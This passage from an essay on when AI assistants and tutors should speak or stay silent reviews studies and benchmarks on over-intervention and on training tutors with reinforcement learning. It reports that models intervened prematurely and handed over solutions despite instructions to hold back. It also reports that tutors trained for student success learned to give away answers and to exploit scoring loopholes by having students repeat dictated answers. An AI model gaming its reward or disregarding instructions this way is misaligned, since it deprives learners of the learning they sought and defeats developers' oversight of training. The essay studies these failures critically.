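In 2013, Joseph Beck and Yue Gong gave the name wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in snow, to practice that never leads to mastery. They counted a student as wheel-spinning if she had worked on ten problems that needed a skill and still hadn't mastered it. This happened in 31 per cent of the combinations of student and skill in one maths program and 38 per cent in another.

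About two-thirds of students had mastered a skill by the tenth problem, and further practice barely raised that share. This gives a tutor a reason to stop waiting, even if it can't tell why a particular student is stuck. A developer could apply the same idea to the programmer by recording how often people stuck on similar bugs for six, ten or twenty minutes go on to find them. Once that share stops rising, more silence is unlikely to help much. The ten-problem limit doesn't apply to her, because she has only one bug and a deadline.

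Research on emotion also suggests that whether a struggle is useful depends on how it develops. Ahtisham and colleagues cite work by Sidney D'Mello and others on confusion, the feeling that accompanies an impasse. Confusion can benefit learning if the learner resolves it, but does harm if it persists and turns into frustration or boredom. A puzzled frown caught on camera is therefore not in itself a reason for the assistant to speak. A frown followed by sighs is better evidence that the user is stuck, although by then the assistant may have waited too long.

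### Predicting an unproductive step

In *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues (2020) built HelpNeed, a predictor for a much more orderly task, writing proofs in formal logic. It classifies each step by speed and efficiency. A step is slow if it takes longer than three-quarters of past students' steps on the same problem. It is efficient if it leaves the student at least as well placed to reach a short proof as she was at the start, based on what past students did from the same point.

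| Type of step | Speed | Efficient? | Help needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-like | Quick | Yes | No |
| Strategic | Slow | Yes | No |
| Opportunistic | Quick | No, but only once | No |
| Far off | Quick | No, for at least the second time running | Yes |
| Futile | Slow | No | Yes |

Under this scheme, a student never gets a hint just for being slow and may make one bad guess without interruption. About a quarter of past steps fell into the two categories that call for help. Students with more of those steps tended to write less efficient proofs on a later test.

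Before each step in a proof, HelpNeed predicts whether the student is about to take an unproductive one. When past students had reached the same point in the proof, it caught 90 per cent of the steps that needed help, with an AUROC of 0.83. When no past student had, it still caught 91 per cent, but the AUROC fell to 0.62, so it must also have flagged most of the steps that needed no help.

That difference matters for an always-on assistant. Thousands of people have misjudged where `range` stops, so the assistant's developer could collect plenty of examples of how they recover. Hardly anyone has debugged this company's invoice program. If the bug came from a quirk of its data files, the assistant would face an unfamiliar problem, and HelpNeed did only a little better than chance on those.

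Maniktala and colleagues tested the predictor in a controlled study. One group received a hint whenever the system expected an unproductive step, while the control group had to ask for hints. Each hint showed a useful statement to derive next but left the student to work out how. On a later test, the group that had received automatic hints wrote shorter proofs in less time. During training, they were also less likely to go without help when they seemed to need it.

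This is some of the best evidence that well-aimed, unrequested help can teach, in contrast to Razzaq and Heffernan's test of hints after every mistake. But the researchers also used short, quick proofs to define productive steps, so the result may not extend to a broader understanding of logic. Unrequested hints may also suit some people better than others. When the team earlier gave frequent hints at random, students with little prior knowledge did better on the test. Among students who knew more, those who used the hints more scored slightly worse, though this link was not statistically significant.

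An assistant's own help can also distort the evidence about whether a user is stuck. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) suggests that students who use HelpNeed's hints produce work that looks like an expert's, so the predictor may stop offering help they still need.

### What helps after the first hint fails

An assistant that can't tell in advance who is stuck can still offer a little help and see what happens. Ahtisham and colleagues examined this in their September 2026 study of 1,260 sessions with an introductory chemistry chat tutor that was instructed never to solve the problem. They found 6,630 turns at which a student made an error, answered with doubt or asked for help. For each one, they checked whether the student's next answer was completely correct.

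Students recovered in 40 per cent of cases at the first sign of trouble, but in only 19 per cent once they had been stuck for six turns or more. The value of each kind of help also changed. The table shows the estimated difference in recovery rate, in percentage points, between replies that included each move and replies that didn't.

| What the tutor did | First turn of the impasse | Fourth turn |
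|---|---|---|
| Asked a planned question | +20 | +3 |
| Asked a follow-up question | +15 | +3 |
| Responded to the student's error | +5 | +12 |

When a tutor's planned question failed, students recovered 28 per cent of the time if the tutor asked a second question, and 40 per cent of the time if the tutor addressed the error instead. "Which months does this loop visit?" may be a good first question for the programmer. But if she replies "January to December", asking her again is unlikely to help, so the assistant should tell her that the loop stops at November and let her find out why.

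A rule against giving answers doesn't produce this progression. In a separate test on 150 of the impasses, a model told to guide students without answering asked a follow-up question every time. The chemistry tutor had instructions to make its hints more specific after each error, but it sometimes kept asking questions instead. Students who left early had often faced repeated requests from the tutor for concepts they couldn't supply.

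These associations may not be causal, because the tutor's moves weren't randomly assigned and students still stuck at the fourth turn may differ from those who recovered at the second. A correct next answer also doesn't show that the student could solve a similar problem later. Because the tutor replied at every turn, the study can't show when silence would have been better.

### Models that step in after fifty characters

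Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did give models the option of silence in *AI Assistants Overassist*. Their benchmark, INT-BENCH, is a game between a "teacher" and a language model that simulates a student.

1. The student, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, writes out its reasoning and answers a problem alone.
2. The teacher, which has the correct solution, sees that reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece it either waits or intervenes.
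3. If it intervenes, it sends one message, and its part in the game ends.
4. The student continues from that point with the message and gives a new answer.

The 1,500 problems were split equally among debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Working alone, the student got 43 per cent of the answers right.

The teachers intervened on 90 per cent of the problems, after seeing 18 per cent of the reasoning on average. In debugging, GPT-5.2 intervened every time, typically after the first 50 characters, which is less than one line of text, so it could hardly have been responding to a mistake. In mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash intervened much less often, on 37 per cent of the problems and on only 13 per cent of those the student would have solved alone.

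In a second version, the teachers saw the whole attempt and whether the answer was right before choosing whether and where to intervene. They intervened on 54 per cent of the problems, and on fewer than 3 per cent of the successful attempts. The student failed 57 per cent of the problems when working alone, so the teachers must have intervened on more than 90 per cent of its failures.

Models can therefore hold back when they have information that the student will succeed. No real assistant has that information, but it can wait for more evidence. The teachers in this game lost nothing by waiting and could send only one message, so speaking after 50 characters was a poor choice even if only the answer mattered. GPT-5.2 still spoke that early in debugging when instructed to intervene only if truly necessary.

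The early interventions raised the student's score. About 26 per cent of them turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 5 per cent did the reverse. When the teachers knew the outcome, only about 1 per cent of interventions did harm. By a rough calculation, the eager teachers raised the share of correct answers by 18 percentage points and those who knew the outcome raised it by 16, with 40 per cent fewer interventions, so most of the extra messages did not improve the score.

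### How people played the same game

Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. Half watched the student's reasoning unfold, and the other half read the whole attempt first. In the table, "solution handover" means any message that gave the full solution, only the answer, or something close to the solution.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Watching the attempt unfold** | | |
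| Intervened | 74% | 94% |
| Intervened when the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% |
| Share of the reasoning seen first | 74% | 24% |
| Interventions that were solution handovers | 41% | 65% |
| **After reading the whole attempt** | | |
| Intervened | 79% | 71% |
| Intervened when the student had succeeded | 40% | 0% |
| Interventions that were solution handovers | 26% | 67% |

When people and models watched the reasoning unfold, people waited about three times as long as models before intervening. This may be partly because people had to stop and type a message, while a model can write one without effort. When they saw the whole attempt, people intervened more often than models did. Some praised a correct answer or pointed out a flawed step that hadn't affected it. A model that checks only whether the answer is right would miss that flaw, just as it would miss that a programmer had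 fixed her loop by luck.

A lack of information is a weaker explanation for the handovers. Models that knew the outcome were more selective about when to speak, but they gave away just as much when they did speak. People gave away less, but about half had no teaching experience, so their behavior shows ordinary restraint rather than what is best for learning. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the teachers, sorted the messages into categories, so a human check would make these percentages more reliable.

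INT-BENCH can't show that the early interventions harmed learning. In a transfer test, Teo and colleagues gave the student, a small model, 300 new problems that needed the same skills. Before each one, the student saw nothing, its own earlier attempt at the related problem, or that attempt with the teacher's help. Neither kind of example made a significant difference. Teo and colleagues suggest that the teachers' messages were too specific to the original problem. But the student's own attempt didn't help either, so the model may be unable to learn from one example. If so, even the best human tutor's help wouldn't have improved its results.

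Unlike a person, the simulated student also writes down all of its reasoning, never gets frustrated, and gains no skill from ten minutes of effort. A real tutor could give a small hint and then a larger one, but these teachers had only one message, which may have led them to put everything into it. The benchmark is good evidence that several models speak too soon and reveal too much when a prompt asks them to teach, though its transfer test adds little.

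### Benchmarks that penalize speaking and benchmarks that don't

Developers improve what they measure, so it matters whether a benchmark includes moments when the assistant should stay silent. EgoProactive, part of a 2026 competition for wearable assistants, includes many. In *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026*, Umapathi (2026) describes the test and his entry, which won the larger-model division. The assistant receives first-person video of someone doing a practical task, along with that person's request for help. About every eight seconds, it must either interrupt or stay silent.

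EgoProactive's score is based on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is zero if either is zero. The score is the average of the F1 for interruptions and the F1 for silences, known as macro-F1. On part of the data released to entrants, a model that never spoke scored 0.31 and one that always spoke scored 0.35. Umapathi's entry scored 0.72 on the final test. He preferred to multiply the two F1 scores and take the square root, because this gives zero to a model that always or never speaks.

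*ProAgentBench* also scores the choice to speak, using recordings of real computer work. It labels a moment as one where the user needed help if the user turned to an AI then, and compares it with similar moments when the user didn't. Most models that relied on prompts alone spoke far too readily. One spoke at 99 per cent of the moments labelled as needing help but was right only half the time it spoke, and still got an F1 of 0.67. The best F1 among these models was 0.71. The labels are poorly suited to studying learning, because a student who asks a chatbot for an answer after ten seconds is counted as needing help.

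Other benchmarks test only whether a model shows initiative. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) scores replies at 624 points in conversations where the user has an unstated need. In one example, a user finishes planning an event and mentions loading the car. A good reply adds that she should pack the projector stand last, because she will need it first. Excluding ties, people preferred replies written to show such initiative in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the skill is worth measuring. But at every scored point, the best reply adds something.

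*π-BENCH* (2026) uses simulated users whose requests leave out requirements, such as a preferred file format. Its score for proactivity is

(requirements the agent meets unasked + requirements it asks about) / all hidden requirements.

The formula doesn't count needless questions, so an agent that asked about every possible requirement could score 100 per cent while driving its user away. This is less of a flaw for a chatbot, because the user starts the conversation in both benchmarks. A developer who used them to tune an always-on assistant would be measuring how willing it is to speak, but not whether it can hold back.

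### Accuracy when silence is nearly always right

Moments for silence must also be included in the right proportion. The imaginary working day has 2,880 decisions, ten of which call for help. One assistant never speaks. An eager one catches all ten moments but raises 29 false alarms, and a selective one catches six and raises six false alarms. The last column uses the earlier values of 0.6 for wanted help and 0.2 for a false alarm.

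| Assistant | Accuracy | F1 for speaking | False alarms per hour | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 99.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eager | 99.0% | 0.41 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Selective | 99.7% | 0.55 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is the same for the silent and selective assistants because each makes ten mistakes. It ranks the eager assistant last, although it at least does some good. F1 ranks the three correctly here, but it doesn't measure how much harm each kind of error does. If one of the four moments the selective assistant missed was when the only copy of the invoices was overwritten, the eager assistant was the better choice.

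Scores on a test where help is often needed are also a poor guide to how an assistant would perform on a normal day. In EgoProactive's released videos, 54 per cent of the decisions called for an interruption. If an assistant spoke at 80 per cent of the moments that call for help and at 20 per cent of the others, 83 per cent of its interruptions on those videos would be right. During the programmer's day, the same assistant would make eight useful remarks and 574 useless ones, so about 1 per cent would be right.

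### What a good test would measure

A test of restraint should include long stretches in which the assistant has no reason to speak, and count false alarms per hour. *Omni-Life* (2026) comes close. It includes 400 videos, and in 110 of them the assistant passes only if it stays silent throughout. It also counts unwanted responses per minute of time when the assistant should be silent. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) checks whether an assistant speaks again after a person has refused its help.

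Evaluations should count missed help separately, because some systems stay silent too often and a single score could hide this. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an assistant that listens to group conversations and corrects errors or fills gaps in people's knowledge. In synthetic conversations, it stayed silent 97 per cent of the time when people sorted things out themselves, but it also missed 166 of the 720 errors it should have raised. Fu and colleagues also summarize the tradeoff between benefit and burden over a range of settings, which lets a developer see how much more help an assistant would miss if it raised fewer false alarms.

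Timing is harder to score. *DIVE* (2026) marks the earliest moment at which a mistake becomes visible. A warning about the invoices should be timed from that moment, but rewarding a tutor for speaking soon after it would penalize letting someone find her own mistake. *When Should AI Chime In?* records where people disagreed about the right moment to speak. A test for learners should record this too, along with how much of the answer each remark revealed.

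No recording can show what would have happened if the assistant had acted differently. To find out, researchers would have to let the assistant decide when to speak, then withhold some of its remarks at random. If half of the users recovered without a remark and 60 per cent recovered with one, about 390 moments with a remark and 390 without would probably be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if many came from the same people. To measure learning as well, the researchers would need a delayed transfer test. They should exempt warnings about irreversible mistakes, because withholding one could let a user permanently lose something important, such as the company's invoices.

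## Whether a model can be trained to hold back

Telling a model to show restraint may not be enough. In INT-BENCH, GPT-5.2 spoke after about one line of a debugging attempt, even when instructed to step in only if truly necessary. Developers can also try to train a model to hold back, but they need a score that rewards restraint.

### Why approval favours an answer

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on judgements of its replies. Macina and colleagues argue that both stages push it towards answering. The text contains many questions followed directly by answers. The judgements usually concern one reply at a time, so a question that only helps three messages later gets no credit. "Which months does this loop visit?" might lead the programmer to her mistake, but someone who compares it with "Change 12 to 13" on the spot will probably prefer the answer.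 Ordinary training also looks for the best response to a prompt, which assumes that a response is needed. *When2Speak* (2026) addresses this gap with a dataset for teaching models when to join a group conversation.

A model can learn some restraint from users' reactions if rejections count against it. Suppose a developer gives a model 0.6 points for a suggestion the user accepts, subtracts 0.2 for one the user rejects, and gives nothing for silence. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion scores 0.6p − 0.2(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.25. A model trained on this score would learn Horvitz's threshold for the programmer's original numbers, with acceptance used as a proxy for whether the user wanted help.

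In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the ones that scored well. Imitating good suggestions is less useful for teaching a model to hold back because, as GitHub found with its coding tool, a model doesn't learn from good examples what makes a suggestion bad. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrained its autocomplete using reinforcement learning on live use. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

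So a company can use approval to train a model to be quieter, but the score gives full marks for every suggestion the user accepts, including "Change 12 to 13". If the programmer loses 0.5 in learning by getting the answer (L = 0.5), that answer is worth only 0.1 to her, yet the model earns 0.6. Acceptance can also be a poor measure of ordinary usefulness. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to count how much accepted text stays in the code, which shows whether the code was useful but not whether the programmer understood it.

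### TutorRL and the penalty for telling

To reward a model for teaching, a developer has to measure what the student can do after the conversation. Training takes thousands of conversations, so researchers use a simulated student, as in INT-BENCH. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, using a method called TutorRL.

1. The tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, discusses a maths problem with the simulated student.
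2. The student tries the same problem several times with the whole conversation in view. The share of correct answers is its solve rate.
3. Another model checks whether the tutor gave the solution away and whether it was helpful. If the conversation fails either check, the tutor loses a penalty, λ.

The reward is therefore the solve rate for a conversation that passes, and the solve rate minus λ for one that fails. The penalty has to be large because a student who can still see the answer can copy it. If giving the answer produces a solve rate of 0.95 and hints produce 0.60, the tutor earns more by giving the answer unless λ is above 0.35. On a harder problem, where hints produce only 0.20, λ has to be above 0.75, so the right penalty depends on the problem.

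| Version of the tutor | Rise in solve rate, in percentage points | Conversations in which it gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 90% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 11% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5% |

Without a penalty for giving away solutions, training the tutor to help the student succeed made it three times as likely to do so. It gave them away even when its instructions forbade it, sometimes by leaving the student only a sum such as "2 + 3 = ?" to work out. Higher penalties mostly reduced this, though not steadily, and the student solved fewer problems. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed transfer test would measure learning better, and that no real students used their tutor.

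In *AdaTutor*, Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) also trained a tutor on students' success with the original problem, but let it choose among six kinds of help. On one set of maths problems, simulated students eventually solved 8 per cent if the tutor always gave hints and 66 per cent if it always gave worked examples. The trained tutor opened with a worked example 80 per cent of the time. That could be right for beginners, as Sweller would expect. But retrying the same problem mainly shows which help gets a student through it, so a tutor trained on this score can't learn when a student would benefit more from struggling.

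### A new problem, without the tutor's words

Macina and colleagues built on TutorRL but changed the test instead of tuning the penalty. Their method, EDUARDO, tests the simulated student on a new problem that needs the same idea. In one pair, the tutor discusses how to find m² − 2m + 1 when m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. The equation shows that m² − 2m is 7, so the answer is 8. The test then asks for r² − 5r + 10, where r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. The same reasoning gives 14, but copying the 8 from the first problem doesn't help the student find it.

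Before the test, the system also replaces everything the tutor said with the word "hidden", so the student sees only its own side of the conversation. The student can use the fact that m² − 2m equals 7 if it worked that out and wrote it down, but not if only the tutor pointed it out.

Each conversation must also meet two pass-or-fail conditions, which another language model checks.

- The tutor says nothing false and leaves none of the student's mistakes uncorrected.
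- The tutor doesn't hand over the solution. It fails if it gives the answer first, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. Phrasing the giveaway as a question doesn't help.

The score is based on how much the student improves. Let "before" be the share of attempts at the new problem that the student gets right without tutoring, and "after" the share it gets right following the conversation. If the student improves,

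gain = (after − before) / (1 − before).

If the student's score doesn't improve, the gain is after − before. The student solved the problem about r in 6 of 16 attempts before any tutoring, or 0.375. If it solves 11 of 16 afterwards, or 0.6875, the gain is 0.3125/0.625 = 0.5, half the distance to a perfect score. Because of the division, a tutor can achieve as large a gain on a problem the student finds hard as on an easier one.

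A positive gain shrinks if the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long. If the tutor fails either condition, it gets −0.2 regardless of the student's score.

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| Student rises from 6 to 11 of 16 after short messages | 0.5 |
| Same rise, but every message is twice the length limit | 0.25 |
| Student falls from 6 to 4 of 16 | −0.125 |
| Tutor hands over the solution or says something false | −0.2 |

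Telling the student the answer should no longer raise the test score, so the penalty for telling doesn't have to outweigh a benefit. Macina and colleagues could therefore use the same settings for models of very different sizes. They still had to close loopholes. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked them to repeat it, which put the answer among the words the student was allowed to keep. The first condition now also fails a tutor that dictates what the student should write.

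### Why the tutor still gave answers away

One might expect a tutor to stop telling students the answer once it is no longer rewarded for doing so. To check, Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor, leaving out one part of the method each time. The last column shows how an automatic scorer rated the tutor's replies against those of human teachers at the same point in recorded lessons.

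| Version | Average gain | Handed over the solution | Judged better than the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the two conditions, the tutor handed over solutions about twice as often, yet the student's gain was almost the same. The simulated student did about as well whether it worked out the method or copied it, so training didn't discourage the tutor from giving solutions away. The 13 per cent in the last row is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages were blank, and a blank message can't reveal a solution. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

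This result also shows a limit of simulated students. In the Turkish school trial, students who could get answers during practice did worse in the exam, so L was positive for them, but for the simulated student it was close to zero. The tutor learned to withhold solutions because the researchers had made that a condition, and the training gave no evidence that withholding them helps. This kind of training can make a tutor follow a theory of how people learn, but it can't show that the theory is right or how much help is best.

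How often a model gives away the solution also depends heavily on the study. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B gave it away in 29 per cent of conversations in TutorRL and 93 per cent in EDUARDO, which used different prompts and judges. The largest EDUARDO tutor gave away the solution in 9 per cent of conversations, the same rate as before training.

Training did change how that tutor taught. In a separate set of simulated lessons, it asked the student to justify an answer in 22 per cent of its moves, up from 9 per cent, and supplied answers in 2 per cent, down from 16 per cent. But it stopped assigning independent work. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefits of independent work appear over several problems, while each training conversation covers only one. The training therefore doesn't reward the tutor for assigning work that helps the student with later problems.

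That is a serious gap for anyone who wants an assistant to let people struggle. A longer training session could cover several problems, remove the tutor for some of them and test the student at the end. But this would work only if the simulated student benefited from practice. The current one doesn't change between problems and keeps only the text of a conversation.

TutorRL and EDUARDO train what a tutor says but not whether it speaks. In both, the tutor and student take turns, so the tutor can't stay silent while the student works. An always-on assistant trained this way might learn to ask "Which months does this loop visit?" instead of giving the answer, but it could still interrupt with that question in the first minute of the user's work.

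### Teaching a model to choose silence

A model can learn to stay silent if silence is one of the responses it can give. In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 88,000 group discussions in which an AI called Nexus speaks once, for example to correct a factual error. They then trained a model to read each discussion and, at each turn, produce either Nexus's remark or a special marker that means "say nothing".

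When silence was the right choice, the trained model stayed silent 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.7 per cent for the same model without this training. A much smaller model that only decided whether to speak stayed silent in 93.2 per cent of these cases and ran five times as fast.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because Patel and colleagues' measure of timing counts only the turns that call for silence, so a model that never spoke would score 100 per cent. Every discussion also contains exactly one remark from Nexus, so the model was never given a conversation that needed no help.

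Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, measured both kinds of error. Their system follows a conversation and can show the user a hint of one to three words, such as a name they are trying to remember. One small model is used both to determine whether a hint is needed and to write it. At each pause, the model processes the conversation partway through its layers and estimates whether a hint is needed. If not, it stops there to save computation. Otherwise, it runs the remaining layers and writes the hint.

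About 12 per cent of the 28,058 pauses in the test called for a hint. The better of the model's two versions gave one at 84 per cent of those pauses and at 3 per cent of the others, so roughly one hint in five was a false alarm. Training made a large difference. The trained model had an F1 score of 0.82, while a general-purpose model that relied on instructions scored 0.14 on a smaller sample, or 0.19 with four examples.

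At the same rates, the programmer's assistant would catch eight of the ten moments when she wants help and raise about 84 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also block some good hints. In a version with separate models for the two decisions, limiting false alarms to 1 per cent of the pauses that needed no hint also blocked about a fifth of the correct hints. Developers would also have to set the threshold again whenever they changed the model, since a threshold that suits one model can make another speak far too often or too rarely.

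The main weakness is that the labels came from a language model, which wrote the conversations and decided which pauses called for a hint. Talukder and Haque's system therefore learned to match that model's choices. On recordings of real meetings, a similar model predicted the right moments about as well as a baseline that used only simple information about the meeting. Models can evidently learn to stay silent where the labels mark silence as correct, but someone still has to find out when silence is right for people.

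### Learning from a tap

Users can supply some of the labels themselves. *Tap-to-Adapt* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) describes a voice agent that decides five times a second whether to respond, based on the last 15 seconds of sound. The user taps the screen to start a response if the agent stays silent when one is wanted, or to stop the agent if it speaks at the wrong time. The agent updates itself during use, treating taps that start a response as examples of when to speak and taps that stop one as examples of when not to.

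Twenty people used the agent for 80 minutes each. Every six minutes they chatted with the experimenter for two minutes, so that the agent could learn to stay out of other people's conversations. Both kinds of tap became significantly less frequent over the session. Agents that began with what they had learned from the first ten people needed fewer corrections from the next ten.

Some of that improvement came from the users, who changed how fast they spoke and how long they paused to suit the agent. Some waited when it was late or stopped talking when it was early. He and colleagues had no comparison group whose agent didn't learn, so the fall in taps doesn't measure how much the agent improved. The agent was also mostly learning when to answer someone who was already talking to it, which is easier than deciding whether to offer help.

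Dismissals would still be useful to an always-on assistant because they show when a particular person finds it annoying. But a tap to start the assistant can correct a missed intervention only if the user knows that help is available. Taps also show what the user wants at that moment. If the programmer taps for the answer every time she is frustrated, the assistant will learn to give her answers at those times, even if she set out to learn Python.

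### Stopping where the user has a decision to make

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, avoided approval altogether. They trained a code autocomplete to write only what is predictable and leave the decisions to the programmer. Their idea comes from a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's next action affects what happens later. In their version, it is the information that the next piece of text gives about the finished program. This can't exceed the uncertainty about what that next piece will be:

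information about the future ≤ uncertainty about the next action.

A programmer loses little by letting the assistant type code that anyone could predict, because typing it herself would give her little influence over the program. A choice that is hard to predict may matter a great deal, so the assistant should leave it to her.

To turn this into training data, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of the remaining text. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold, and then stop. Suppose the programmer has typed `for month in`. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to `range(1,` and 0.7 to `13` coming next, so the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant suggests `range(1,` and leaves the upper limit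 to the programmer.

In a trial, 18 people spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained one whose suggestions had a maximum length.

| | Trained to stop | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the assistant that had learned to stop. By these figures, they accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. An approval score based on the number of accepted suggestions would therefore have ranked the less popular assistant higher.

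However, code that a model can predict may be new to the user. A stronger model might assign 99 per cent probability to the 13 in a loop over the months and fill it in, so the programmer would never learn why it's needed. Beginners often need to practise the routine code that Ellis and colleagues' method writes for them. The trial used competition-style programming problems and didn't test what people could do without the assistant. The method protects the user's control over what the program does, but any benefit to her learning is untested.

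### Saving the user's attention

An assistant might also stay silent now so that the user will listen later. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this. At each step, a simulated person makes a familiar or unfamiliar decision, and the AI can give advice. The model defines engagement as the probability that the person follows the advice. Advice that the person didn't need lowers engagement by 30 per cent. Engagement rises when advice prevents a mistake or when the person makes a mistake alone.

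Suppose engagement starts at 1 and the AI gives three pieces of advice about familiar decisions, which this person always gets right anyway. Engagement falls to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. The person then faces an unfamiliar decision, which they would get right only 30 per cent of the time alone. With full engagement, the AI's advice would guarantee a correct decision. With engagement at 0.34, the chance is 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.3, or about 0.54. The three unneeded pieces of advice have reduced the benefit of the fourth from 70 percentage points to about 24, a drop of almost two-thirds.

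The AI can't observe a person's engagement, so it estimates engagement from their decisions and plans several steps ahead. In one simulation of 100 decisions, the AI mostly stayed silent when the task was familiar.

| Policy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Planned advice | 91% |
| Always advise | 85% |
| Never advise | 77% |

With PRISM, a developer has to set the penalty for a false alarm. Here the penalty depends on what the user later ignores, which would help the programmer who stops reading her assistant's messages and misses the warning about the invoices. Training also rewards the AI for correct decisions rather than for engagement itself, so it doesn't encourage the AI to seek attention for its own sake.

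Steyvers and Mayer chose the rules for how engagement changes and haven't tested them on people. Their AI is never wrong. If it were, a user who listened to it less might sometimes be better off. When they lowered the simulated person's accuracy on familiar tasks to 80 per cent, the best policy was to advise every time. The simulated person also never learns, so the AI holds back only to preserve engagement and would give every answer to someone who kept listening.

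### Randomizing the decision to speak

Withholding some of an assistant's remarks at random would help to test it and could also supply data for training it. Researchers in mobile health do something similar in micro-randomised trials. They make a new random choice for each person at every decision point, whereas an ordinary trial assigns each person to one treatment for the whole study. For example, an app that encourages walking might choose at random five times a day, with even odds, whether to send a prompt, and then count the steps the person takes in the next thirty minutes. Over six weeks, each person would provide 210 randomised decision points.

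The app sends prompts at random, so the average difference in steps between moments with a prompt and moments without one is the prompt's effect. The researchers can also check whether prompts work better in the evening, or stop working after a few weeks as people tire of them. Health apps can use this method to learn when to intervene because, as An notes, they have a validated outcome that appears soon after each decision.

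A general assistant needs an outcome it can observe whether it speaks or stays silent. That rules out acceptance of hints, because a user can't accept a hint she never saw. Some possible outcomes for the programmer are below.

| Outcome | When it appears | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the failing test passes | Minutes | Full answers |
| Her rating of how the last ten minutes went | Minutes | Pleasant interactions, and asking for the rating is itself an interruption |
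| Whether the fix is still in the code a week later | Days | Correct answers |
| Whether she can use the same rule later without help | Weeks | Whatever taught her most |

The last outcome comes closest to measuring learning, and it is a version of EDUARDO's new-problem test for real people. The trial should count every later occasion that calls for the rule, such as the loop over January, and not only later mistakes, because someone who has learned the rule may not make any. On those occasions, the assistant would have to stay silent for a few minutes whether or not it had helped the first time, because helping again would hide the effect of the earlier help.

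A company with many users could probably do this. It would again need about 780 occasions to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of people who use the rule correctly on their own. If only a fifth of the randomised moments lead to such an occasion within a month, the company needs 3,900 moments. A thousand consenting users who each get stuck once a week would supply them in four weeks, and the last results would come in a month later.

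A measure that takes two months is too slow for training that updates a model every few hours, so developers would want a quicker one as well. A short unaided task on the same day, like the one Liu and colleagues gave people after removing their chatbot, might work. But developers would first have to show that it predicts what people can do weeks later, because in Roediger and Karpicke's study, the method that gave students better results after five minutes gave them worse results after a week.

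Even a validated measure of learning would be the wrong outcome to measure for the accountant, who only wants a finished report. A trial that pooled accountants with people learning Python might produce an average result that suits neither group, so the assistant should ask people about their goals before randomizing them.
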